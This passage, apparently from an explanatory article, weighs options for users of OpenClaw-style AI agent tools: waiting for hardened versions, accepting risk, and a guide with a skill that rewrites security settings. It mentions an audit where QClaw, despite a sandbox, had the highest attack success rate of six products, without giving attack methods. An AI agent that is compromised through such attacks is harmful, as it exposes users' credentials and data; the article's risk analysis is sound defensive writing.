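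A third option is to wait for hardened versions. The agencies advise caution "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", and the audit led to fixes. But it is hard to know when a version is safe enough to use. QClaw comes with a sandbox from Tencent's security software, yet it had the highest attack success rate of the six products. Some of those attacks may have stayed inside the sandbox, but a maker's promise of extra protection is not enough to show that a product is safe.

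Some people accept the risk because they find the tools useful. Steinberger acknowledges that "nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default", but argues that public scrutiny made OpenClaw safer more quickly. Accepting the risk can be reasonable for a hobbyist with backups and a spare account. It is harder to defend when the agent can reach customers' data or a library that thousands of other people install, because those customers and users would share the damage without having agreed to the risk.

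Users also have to understand the risk before they can accept it, and many of OpenClaw's newer users may not. Zheng and colleagues wrote their guide for these users. It includes seven sets of instructions and a skill that changes the security settings automatically. The skill could help people who would never edit a configuration file, but they would first have to trust another third-party skill with control over those settings.
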